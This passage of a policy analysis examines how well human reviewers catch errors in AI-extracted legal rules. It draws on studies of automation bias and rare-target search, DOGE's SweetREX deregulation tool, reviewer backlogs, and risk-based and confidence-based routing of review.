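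**Translation back into prose.** A model can translate a record or program back into ordinary language for a reviewer or another model to compare with the regulation. This is a good way to expose a wrong "and" or a "must" that should be "may". But the translation may only repeat the names the extraction model gave its conditions. If a condition is called "enrolled in higher education", the prose will match the regulation whatever the program counts as higher education. A program that counted every college course would wrongly apply the restriction to someone in a course outside the regular curriculum, whom FNS says it doesn't cover, but the translation would still look correct. A model trained on SNAP rules may even add an exemption that is missing from the record, which would hide the omission.

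A record based on outdated law could pass all five checks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 273.5 Students* (2010) required 20 hours of paid work a week but did not yet let states average the hours. A record drawn from it could be well formed, consistent, faithful to its source and acceptable to every model given the same text. Software can easily catch this problem by comparing the source's date with that of the latest amendment.

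### Why a computer-checked proof is different

Mathematicians can rely on a computer-checked proof even if nobody has read all of it. The proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, so mathematicians who trust the checker only need to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant to prove. That statement is usually far shorter than the proof. If the same method worked for rule extraction, an agency could accept a million lines of code after reading a page or two.

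A checker could prove that a benefits program follows a formal statement of the student rule, but the regulation is in English, so someone has to write that statement first. An extractor might drop an exemption or misread "unfit" when writing it, and the proof wouldn't catch the error. There is usually no official interpretation to copy because, as Horner and colleagues point out, only courts can give an authentic one, and they do so only for provisions disputed before them.

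Proofs can still be useful for narrower purposes. An official could require that the student rule never exclude anyone aged 17 or younger, and software could try to prove this for every possible applicant instead of testing only a few cases. The proof would fail for the record that joined the exemptions with "and", which would expose the error. But the official would first have to read the regulation to know that the requirement is correct.

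If a legislature enacted a formal version of a rule as law, a checker could compare programs with the law itself, but people would still have to make sure that the formal version expressed the policy they wanted. Chaudhri and colleagues recommend a more cautious approach, in which agencies publish structured versions of important regulations but the ordinary text keeps its legal authority.

### Would accuracy be enough?

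The case for replacing human review combines the claims that models will become accurate enough and that accuracy alone would justify the replacement. Better models could establish only the first claim.

The studies so far don't show whether models will become accurate enough. De Jure's extraction models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and two models with only 8 billion parameters, all far less capable than the best models of December 2026. A current model might well include the fourth HIPAA factor if it received the full text. But the study's high scores don't show that any model is accurate enough, because nobody compared the scores with lawyers' judgements.

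Chaudhri and colleagues call for shared benchmarks and expert-annotated collections of regulations from several fields, which would give much better evidence. Experts would have to do a good deal of annotation to establish that a pipeline can do without it, but they would not have to read every record, and the same annotations could be used to test many pipelines.

Whether accuracy would be enough depends on the rule. It would almost be enough for an exemption such as "age 17 or younger". If lawyers found one error in 10,000 such records, and human reviewers missed more than that, making an official read each record would waste money and might introduce new mistakes.

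Other parts of the student rule have no single correct interpretation. FNS lets each state decide what counts as physical or mental unfitness, and a state may include students who are chronically homeless. The work-study exemption requires a student to "anticipate actually working" during the term, and FNS also lets states define that phrase. A model can draft possible definitions and estimate how many students each would cover, but an official with the authority to interpret the rule has to choose one.

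## How well people find errors in extracted rules

Several experiments cast doubt on an assumption behind the case for human review, that a well-placed reviewer will see an error once they look. They suggest that an official who knows the student rule, has the regulation open and can change the record might still overlook a missing exemption. However, none of the experiments tested officials reading rule records that a model had drafted.

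### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy provision

The closest evidence comes from people who coded legal rules themselves. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which fifteen teams turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software. Five teams had a single computer scientist, four had two computer scientists, and six had a computer scientist and a law student. Each team built a small web tool where users could answer questions about their situation and find out whether the provision applied.

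Bankruptcy frees people from most debts, but section 523(a) of the Code lists debts that survive it. The teams' extract covered debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child support, and obligations to repay certain educational benefits, unless repayment would cause "undue hardship". Under settled law, courts assess each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student debt must keep paying the first but may be freed from the second.

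Only two of the fifteen tools handled the three kinds of debt correctly. Some teams concluded that people could wipe out a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped at that answer without reaching student debt.

Adding a law student to a team made almost no difference. Five of the six mixed teams got the structure wrong (83 percent), as did eight of the nine teams of computer scientists (89 percent). The groups are too small to show that legal training doesn't help, since one more correct mixed team would have lowered the first figure to 67 percent. But a team that includes someone with legal training can still produce a faulty rule.

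Several of the law students explained the provision correctly, but problems arose when they passed it on to their partners. Most wrote an outline or flowchart, and some never specified what the tool should do for a person with two kinds of debt, so the partner guessed. Few of the law students then checked the result. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one team, the computer scientist found an error, ran the program again with slightly different answers, saw no error and said that it worked, and the law student agreed to submit it.

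Escher and colleagues found the faults by entering hypothetical people with more than one kind of debt. A law student who knew that courts treat each kind of debt separately could have quickly suggested such a test case.

The participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tools on a public website for legal advice. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, would also have let court clerks record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. The law students were right to refuse, but their reason was that the law is too nuanced for such a tool, and general doubts like this don't help a reviewer find a missing exemption.

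"Undue hardship" caused a different problem, because none of the computer science teams used either of the tests that US appeals courts apply. Most of these courts follow the *Brunner* test, under which debtors must prove that they could not keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two courts follow a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. Six of the teams simply asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out.

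The law students knew that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams made it stricter than the courts do. They believed that code needs sharp boundaries, so many replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have released people above that line from their student debts. The person with legal training introduced this error, and a second lawyer with the same belief about code might well have approved it.

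These failure rates may not hold for human review. The legal experts were second- and third-year students, not bankruptcy lawyers. A serious project would take weeks and follow a test plan. The teams worked for a few hours, though all of them finished with time to spare. No language model wrote a draft, and nobody was assigned separately to review one. People may find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. On the other hand, the participants had worked through the provision closely enough to program it, which a reviewer with a finished record hasn't done.

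In one of the two successful teams, a computer scientist thought that the rules on the different debts depended on each other. A teammate looked up the provision, found a guide from a consumer law organisation and persuaded the computer scientist that the rules were independent. In the other successful team, the law student kept returning to the law during the work and made an effort to understand the code. Teams that divided up the legal research, by contrast, tended to accept whatever each partner reported.

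### Checking a machine's legal findings

People in the bankruptcy experiment trusted each other too much. People can also trust machines too much, which is called automation bias. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues measured it on legal documents in a randomised study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026). They tested a tool designed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company that has bought someone's unpaid debt sues and the person doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company by default, but only if its papers meet a list of requirements. The tool, which runs on GPT-4.1, marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relied on.

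After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They did half of the reviews with the tool and half without. Averaged over seven requirements, they were right 88.4 percent of the time without the tool and 93.7 percent with it. They were also about a quarter faster with the tool. The tool alone would have been right 92.7 percent of the time.

This result supports machine assistance more than human review, because the students added only one percentage point to the tool's own accuracy, a gain the researchers did not find statistically significant. The tool was wrong 7.3 percent of the time, and the students corrected more than half of those mistakes. Since they still gained only one point, they must have been wrong where the tool was right on at least 2.6 percent of all answers. Some automation bias remained, since students accepted wrong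 recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Overriding or failing to confirm correct recommendations seems to have done about as much damage.

The quotations probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while evidence they could check themselves reduced this. A rule record that quotes its source passage is therefore safer to review than one with a persuasive summary of the model's reasoning.

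People still have to check the evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught this, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Either could have found the problem by looking the cases up.

The Los Angeles study doesn't show how well people find omitted rules. Lawyers had fixed the list of requirements, so the tool could misjudge a requirement but couldn't omit one. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI-written legal draft cannot reveal omissions even in principle, because finding them requires redoing the work. This is slightly too pessimistic for rule extraction, since a missing exemption is in a regulation that the reviewer can read in full, whereas a court decision missing from a legal brief could be anywhere in the case law.

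Review has clearly helped in medicine. *For the record*, an overview of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. But the errors were common, so reviewers had good reason to expect them. Clinicians checking notes of their own consultations can also compare them with what they remember, which an official who has never worked with a regulation cannot do. Even in medicine, omissions seem especially hard to spot.

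### Starting from a finished draft

A reviewer may also stay too close to the first version they see, which psychologists call anchoring. There is less evidence of this for legal rules, but the bankruptcy experiment contains some. The computer scientists treated the written outlines as final and sometimes followed them even after the law student had corrected them aloud. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, their partner replied that if there was a problem, it was in the outline. The law student couldn't express the correction in terms of the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged.

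Those outlines were rough, and a model's draft usually looks much more finished. Suppose a record of the student rule lists ten exemptions but omits the one for carers of a child aged 6 to 11. A reviewer who starts from the record will probably miss the error, because all ten listed exemptions are in the regulation and everything seems to match. One who starts from the regulation will probably notice it on reaching the carers' exemption and finding no match in the record.

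### Rare errors and wandering attention

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants often missed the tool when few of the pictures contained one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, the share of missed targets rose from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent when the only change was that targets appeared less often.

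Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade article, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common. Because the cancers were the same, how hard they were to see can't explain the difference.

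Reviewers may be even more likely to miss an error when that kind of error is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million rounds of a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags but only 27 percent of the ultra-rare ones. This gap could be partly because players had hardly ever seen the rarest items. A reviewer who has never seen a particular kind of extraction error would have the same problem.

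Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people remained about as good at telling them from everything else but wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift did not differ significantly between novices and professionals, but it was larger when people were told after every answer whether they had been right. Rule reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured studies with large effects.

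In experiments where people sort items into categories, they sometimes widen a category as real examples of it become rarer. Similarly, a rule reviewer who gets no feedback and rarely sees a true error might start to treat harmless differences in wording as errors, which wastes time and can make a correct record wrong.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a coloured T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half of the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The result depends on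 people's own reports, and looking for a letter is duller than reading most regulations.

Classic experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert over a long period, used signals that soon disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A rule record does too, so the reviewer can reread it, but someone who has just approved 200 correct records may see little reason to.

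All of these are visual tasks that take seconds, and the person knows what the target looks like. Comparing two legal texts is slower and takes more reasoning, so the exact figures won't carry over. The Los Angeles court offers an example with legal documents. It had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented the judgment.

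Rarity can't fully explain that. Court staff had about four minutes per case and no standard checklist, while the unaided law students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. The students rejected the case in 8 of the 11 reviews that involved a defect of this kind. People with enough time and a clear checklist can find rare errors, though not all of them.

### When the model improves

If rarity makes errors harder to catch, a better model makes each remaining error more likely to get past the reviewer, but the total number of errors can still fall. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rule records. An older model gets half of them wrong, which is plausible given that GPT-4o got only 40 percent of paragraphs fully right at the first attempt in Singhal and Breaux's test. A newer model gets 20 wrong. The miss rates below come from the laboratory range, and the share of correct records that reviewers make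 wrong is an assumption.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records before review | 500 | 20 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 40% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 50 | 8 |
| Correct records that reviewers spoil (1%) | 5 | about 10 |
| Wrong records after review | 55 | about 18 |

With the newer model, reviewers are four times as likely to miss each error, yet the agency ends up with a third as many wrong records. The number of missed errors is the number of errors multiplied by the miss rate, so it rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. Here the number of errors falls 25-fold, while a miss rate of 10 percent can't grow more than tenfold.

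A small improvement is riskier. If a new model makes 30 errors instead of 40, but a reassured agency cuts review time so much that reviewers miss 20 percent of errors instead of 10, missed errors rise from 4 to 6. The increase comes from the agency's decision to cut review time.

The table also shows that review may add little when the drafts are already good. With the newer model, reviewers remove 12 errors and introduce about 10. If they introduced errors into 2 percent of the correct records, the agency would end up with more errors than if it had skipped review. So an agency has to check its reviewers' changes as well as the model's drafts, particularly for simple rules that the model rarely gets wrong.

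The miss rate could be well above 40 percent. When laboratory researchers make targets rarer, they keep them equally difficult, but a better model will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first. Omissions and plausible misreadings would then make up a larger share of the 20 remaining errors. Even if reviewers missed all 20, fewer errors would remain than after review of the older model's output, but people might trust the output more and take longer to discover them.

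Even a low error rate produces many errors when the volume is high. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical documentation in which 1.47 percent of cases in AI-written summaries contained invented content and 3.45 percent contained omissions. A reader who checks a few summaries will probably see nothing wrong, but at the same rate, 100,000 cases would include about 3,450 with omissions. Counting errors also doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

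### Does review make faulty systems look safe?

Ben Green, who also worked on the bankruptcy experiment, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. In his view, governments then adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm.

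His argument has some force for extracted rules. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 errors has also approved the other 8, and a claimant who challenges one of those must now contest a rule that an official has signed. An agency might also buy a tool that skips a quarter of a regulation, expecting its reviewers to fill the gaps. Robodebt shows that even a careful investigator can examine a system's rules, find the results accurate and miss that the method is unlawful.

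One reply is that Green wrote about overseeing individual decisions, which people usually make under time pressure. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A rule needs review only once before software applies it to thousands of people, so an agency can justify spending an hour on it. More time alone won't solve the problem, though, because the bankruptcy teams submitted faulty tools with time left over.

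Some evidence suggests that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Green himself cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which child-welfare staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The Los Angeles students caught most of their tool's mistakes, but their own mistakes cancelled out most of the benefit. These results support review where people have their own information or can check the machine's evidence. They provide much less evidence about whether reviewers notice omissions.

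Defenders of review can also argue that it is hard to replace. *Flow-by-Flow* is equally sceptical of people's ability to judge content, but points out that if another AI does the judging, someone must still establish that the second AI is right. Where a provision needs an interpretive choice, an official has to make or adopt it, even if a model catches more errors.

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would still let agencies use human reviewers, but only with evidence that this form of oversight works. For rule extraction, an agency would need to know what share of errors its own reviewers find and how many correct rules they wrongly change. It could measure both, for example by placing known errors among the records, but a policy that only requires an official to approve every rule gives the agency no reason to do so.

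## What it takes to review rules at volume

An agency can't find out how well its reviewers work unless it gives them time to review. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs 5 to 8 minutes to write one rule by hand. At that pace, the official with 3,000 records to approve would need 250 to 400 hours, or about six to ten working weeks instead of one.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

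The Policy→Tests pipeline took about 3 to 7 hours and $20 to produce its 385 rules, while people would have needed 32 to 51 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. At the same rates, 100,000 rules would cost about $5,200 to extract and take 8,300 to 13,300 hours to read once, or roughly 5 to 7 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Assuming an hour of expert time costs $100, a single reading would cost $0.8 million to $1.3 million, at least 160 times as much as the extraction.

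Annotation time only approximates review time. Annotators fill in every field, so a reviewer who only has to check the fields may be faster. But a reviewer also has to follow cross-references, confirm that the text is current and search the source for omissions, which could easily take longer than eight minutes. The hours are also calculated from a typical range, not measured.

Most agencies would also want more than one reading of rules that decide benefits. The table adds a second reader, disputes and legal research. The shares of rules that need this extra work are assumptions.

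| Work on 100,000 rules | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 5 to 8 minutes per rule | 8,300–13,300 |
| Independent second reading | The same pace | 8,300–13,300 |
| Settling disagreements | Two people spend half an hour on each of 10,000 rules | 10,000 |
| Legal research | Two hours on each of 5,000 rules | 10,000 |
| Total | | about 37,000–47,000 |

The total is 20 to 26 person-years. If a tenth of the rules change each year, amendments add two or three person-years annually. The allowance for disagreements may well be too low. When Datla's annotators recorded whom a rule binds, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

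A large government can afford to have 100,000 rules read once. It could probably also pay the $4 million to $5 million for the fuller process, but it would have to find more than twenty people who know both the programmes and the law, and keep some of them on the work permanently. Some collections are much larger. The 676,000 provisions in the DOCKET project would take 31 to 50 person-years to read once.

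A small agency could not realistically read 100,000 rules even once. Two officials who each spend one day a week on review have about 720 hours a year between them, so one reading would take them 12 to 19 years. They could read 3,000 rules once in four to seven months. The fuller process would take them one and a half to two years for the same 3,000 rules, and some of the rules would change in the meantime.

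### A tool for deleting regulations

In 2025 the US government planned a review on this scale, using an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. The Washington Post revealed the plan that July, in a report that beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes. According to a DOGE presentation dated 1 July, the tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected about 100,000 to qualify for trimming, mostly through the automated tool "with some staff feedback", as the Post put it. Agencies had until 1 September to draw up their deletion lists, which the presentation said would take under four weeks, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

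Staff using the tool check a machine's legal conclusion about each section of a regulation against the law behind that section. This is similar to reviewing extracted rules, although the tool doesn't produce rule records for software to apply.

According to the presentation, also quoted by beSpacific, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used the tool to decide on 1,083 sections in less than two weeks. A decision can be to keep a section, and an agency that decides to delete one normally still has to propose the repeal and consider public comments. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* therefore overstates the result when it describes these sections as deleted regulations.

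It is unclear how many people checked the 1,083 sections. The table shows the most time they could have spent on each section, assuming they worked two 40-hour weeks and did nothing else.

| Reviewers | Minutes per section |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 20 | 89 |

A section usually contains several rules. The SNAP student section has about fifteen, if each exemption counts separately. At 5 to 8 minutes per rule, the section would take 75 to 120 minutes. Twenty reviewers might have managed that for sections of this length, although they also had to consider the statute. A single reviewer would have had less time for a whole section than an annotator needs for one rule.

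At an hour and a half per section, 200,000 sections would take 300,000 hours. Agencies would have needed about 1,000 people working on nothing else to finish between the presentation and the September deadline.

DOGE's own estimate implies more work than the two weeks at HUD might suggest. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports on a presentation that gave figures of 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 hours with it. The slide gives these as average hours per regulatory section, from legal research to the final rule, although FedScoop took them as the times for reviewing more than 100,000 public comments. At 2.4 hours each, 1,083 sections would occupy about 32 people for two weeks. The work at HUD may have covered only the first stage, choosing what to keep, so the actual number of people could be much smaller.

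Staff did catch some mistakes. Lambert, in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, quotes the Post's interview with a HUD employee who took part. The tool had flagged several places where a regulation's drafters had supposedly misunderstood the law, but in a couple of them "the AI read the language wrong". This is evidence that reviewers can correct such a tool, but nobody has published a count of the errors they missed.

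According to the presentation, four DOGE lawyers had also "vetted and endorsed" the tool, but approving a tool is different from checking its conclusions about a particular section. A White House spokesperson told the Post that the work was at an early stage and that "no single plan has been approved" (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*).

### Elimination as "the default case"

By August 2025 the tool, or a later version of it, was called SweetREX, after its developer Christopher Sweet, a University of Chicago student who had joined DOGE. beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* reports that the Office of Management and Budget presented it on a video call that month. The instructions for reviewers became public in 2026, after the legal non-profit Democracy Forward requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. They had circulated by email at HUD in late May and early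 June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the released set of documents, describes a review in which staff receive a spreadsheet with one row for each section and the tool's answer to whether a statute requires that section. If the tool answered no and the reviewer selects "agree", the substantive review of that section ends. A reviewer who wants to keep the section has to select "disagree", write three or four sentences on why it is essential, and consider whether parts of it could still be deleted. Deleting a section that the tool would keep takes only about one sentence of explanation. The instructions call the proposed eliminations "the default case".

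An elected government may reasonably decide to keep only regulations that someone can justify. Under the documents, HUD's policy and legal teams also still make the decisions, and lawyers edit the repeal notices before they go to the White House. But whether a statute requires a section is a legal question that a default can't settle. Wrongly keeping a section is also easier to correct than wrongly deleting one, because the agency can delete it later, while restoring a deleted section generally takes a new rulemaking. Yet the procedure requires the longest explanation for keeping a section.

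Some of the tool's nine criteria call for policy judgements rather than readings of what a statute requires. One is whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, and another is whether it impedes innovation. A reviewer who selects "agree" on one of these may be adopting a political choice that a model made.

Fewer lawyers were available to question such choices. According to the instructions, DOGE will discuss staff's changes with them, at times with attorneys "when they are available". By June 2025, HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 percent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). The Government Accountability Office later found that HUD's whole workforce shrank by 29 percent in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026).

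### What remains unknown

No public evidence shows that HUD repealed any rule on the tool's advice. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shows whether HUD did so. HUD's inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool, and the department's press office didn't answer questions about whether HUD had deployed it.

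The prompts would help outsiders judge the tool, because a model told to look for reasons to delete will find more of them. One slide mentions more than 8,000 words of prompts. But Elliott (2026), in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, reported for WIRED that HUD withheld over 100 documents, several because they contained AI prompts or "deliberative AI input". HUD relied on an exemption that protects frank discussion among officials. Harper, who holds a chair on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, warns that this approach could shield any policy that involves an algorithm.

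The government has repealed far fewer rules than DOGE planned. By early July 2026 it had completed 752 deregulatory actions since the previous October and was planning 702 more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. A single action can remove many sections, so these totals aren't directly comparable with the target of 100,000, and the newspaper doesn't link them to the tool.

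Work on AI deregulation has continued. Scott Langmack, who circulated the instructions at HUD, now describes himself as executive director of deregulation AI at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Democracy Forward says the Department of Veterans Affairs has released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) describes a House bill that would have OMB run an AI review of federal regulations every year, with each agency deciding whether to act on the results. If the bill passes, agencies will need reviewers every year.

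### Is human review still possible after staff cuts?

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents in government IT, not rule extraction. He said agents should have minimal privileges, and an agency should let them run without a person only if it manages risk well and monitors its networks continuously.

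Other officials at the same event were more cautious. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, in which case the giver remains responsible. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office said that the government does not have enough oversight of the technology and needs people with the expertise to say "that's not right".

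Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, criticises a Department of Transportation plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel reportedly said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". Staff feared that their job would become proofreading. Ascher argues that an agency that relies too heavily on a model takes a legal risk, because courts examine rules for errors of fact and logic. At two minutes a page, just reading a 300-page draft would take ten hours, thirty times the general counsel's limit for producing it.

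This criticism implies that an agency shouldn't use output it can't review, which is the better position for rules that decide people's benefits. Rojas is right about the shortage of staff, but his safeguards don't carry over to rule extraction. Monitoring can reveal that an agent opened a file it had no reason to open, but it won't reveal that a benefits program is missing an exemption, because the program runs exactly as coded and the network's logs look normal.

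Refusing to use the output also has drawbacks. Old rules stay in force, manual encoding remains slow, and people make serious mistakes without any model, as Colorado's programmers did. An agency short of staff can extract fewer rules, use unreviewed records only to help officials find passages, or read the riskiest records and a sample of the rest. Each option makes better use of a small staff than asking it to approve everything.

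### How a backlog turns review into approval

A backlog forms whenever a model drafts rules faster than people read them. Suppose it produces 1,000 records a week and the agency's one full-time reviewer spends eight minutes on each, finishing 300. After ten weeks, 7,000 records are waiting, more than five months of work. The agency can slow the model down, hire three more reviewers, or let the existing one speed up to 2.4 minutes a record. That pace would stop the backlog from growing, but clearing it would take an even faster one. Speeding up costs nothing at first, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to choose it, although hurried reviewers miss more errors.

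The backlog also limits how many objections reviewers have time to make. At 4.4 minutes per section, a single reviewer at HUD would have had 440 minutes for every 100 sections. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to read a section and agree with the tool, but 10 minutes to read it, check the statute and write an objection. Twenty objections and 80 agreements would take all 440 minutes. If the tool was wrong about 30 sections, the reviewer would have to let at least ten errors through or miss the deadline.

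The agency would then record that staff agreed with the tool 80 percent of the time. A manager could easily conclude that the tool is reliable and allow even less time for the next batch, which would raise the agreement rate further.

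## Choosing which rules people must review

An agency can decide in advance which records its reviewers will read closely, which they will only sample, and which they will leave to software. This can keep reviewers from approving records without properly checking them when a backlog builds up. The agency has to judge how risky each rule is before anyone knows whether its record is wrong.

### Judging a rule's risk

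The expected harm from a record depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how many people it affects, how much each of them would lose, how long an error would go unnoticed, and whether the agency could make up the loss later. People who wrongly lose a benefit may complain, but people who wrongly receive one seldom do, and they may be asked to repay it years later.

Rough numbers are often enough to decide whether a rule needs human review. Suppose 500 students in a state depend on the SNAP exemption for carers of a child aged 6 to 11, and each would lose $200 a month without it. If a faulty record went unnoticed for two years, the error would cost them $2.4 million. If the chance of such an error is 5 percent, the expected loss is $120,000. An hour of expert time costs about $100. Even if the expert had a one in ten chance of catching the error, that hour would save students $12,000 on average.

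The table applies the same reasoning to four rules. The last is from the EU's drinking water directive, and Koniaris and colleagues quote it as an example of a reporting duty.

| Rule and its use | Who loses, and what | Chance of error | Would anyone notice? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP student exemptions, in software that decides applications | Students lose months of food assistance, and back payment comes too late for missed meals | High, with eleven exemptions, some of which have conditions of their own | Seldom, because the refusals look consistent | Full review |
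| A bank's duty to send its supervisor a quarterly report, in the bank's compliance database | The bank may pay a fine | Moderate, for example a wrong deadline | Probably, when the report doesn't arrive | Sampled review |
| The state agency's duty to specify in its plan that it averages students' hours, in a list of the agency's duties | The agency breaks a federal rule, but no student loses a benefit directly | Moderate | Possibly, when a federal official reads the plan | Sampled review |
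| Member states' duty to notify the European Commission of certain national rules, in a catalogue for counting reporting duties | Analysts miscount by one | Low, because it is one plain sentence | Yes, if an analyst reads the article before proposing a change | Automatic checks only |

In full review, a person compares the whole record with its source and with any definitions it uses. In sampled review, software checks every record, a person reads a random sample, and the agency extends the review if the sample contains errors. At the lowest level, software checks the format and version date and looks for possible contradictions, and a person reads the record only if a check fails.

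The level of review depends on how a rule is used as well as on the rule itself. If a government department started using the catalogue to decide which notifications to send, a wrong entry could put the country in breach of EU law, so the record would need at least sampled review. An agency should therefore sort records by review level again whenever another program starts to use them.

### Rules that always need full review

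People should review every rule of certain kinds, however low the estimated risk. Rules that involve an interpretive choice are one such kind, because an official can't adopt a reading without knowing what it is. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 readings doesn't give legal authority to the other 2,000.

Exceptions need full review because models extract them badly, as Singhal and Breaux's test showed, and because a reviewer can't tell from the output alone that one is missing.

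Definitions that many rules use need human review because a mistake in one affects every rule that uses it. If 40 rules refer to "institution of higher education" and the record of that definition is wrong, all 40 will give wrong results, even though each may match its own source passage. Checking the definition would catch the problem, and it means reviewing one record instead of 40.

Rules that end or deny a benefit need full review, even if they affect few people, because the loss starts at once and an appeal takes time. In Colorado, the invented income limits affected only women with breast or cervical cancer, a small group, so ranking rules only by the number of people affected would have put these limits near the bottom.

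A reviewer who has to confirm that all eleven student exemptions are present will read even one as simple as "17 or younger", so fully reviewing it adds little work.

These four kinds may include most of the rules in a benefits regulation. An agency that can't read them all should extract fewer rules or hire reviewers, rather than move some to a lower level of review to meet a deadline.

Software can do much of the sorting by searching the source for words such as "unless" and "except" and counting how many records use each definition. A model can also label the records, but if it mistakes an exception for an ordinary condition, that error makes the record wrong and also makes it look safe. The agency should therefore let automatic signals raise a record's level but not lower it.

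### Routing by the model's confidence

Another way to save time is to let reviewers read only the records the model is unsure about. Koniaris's team proposes this for EU reporting duties. Their software uses the probabilities behind the model's answer to calculate a confidence score for each sentence it picks out. It provisionally accepts sentences that score above a chosen threshold and refers the rest to an expert. The team argues that experts would have much less to check because the models' precision is 85 to 87 percent. At that precision, 13 to 15 of every 100 sentences the models pick out are not reporting duties. A higher threshold sends these to an expert only if they score lower than the correct ones.

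How far an agency can trust the scores depends on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 950 of 1,000 records scored at 95 percent should be correct. If lawyers check those records and find 150 errors instead of 50, the model is overconfident, and a threshold meant to allow a 5 percent error rate allows 15 percent. To measure calibration, the agency groups records by score, has lawyers check some from each group, and compares the share that are correct with the group's score.

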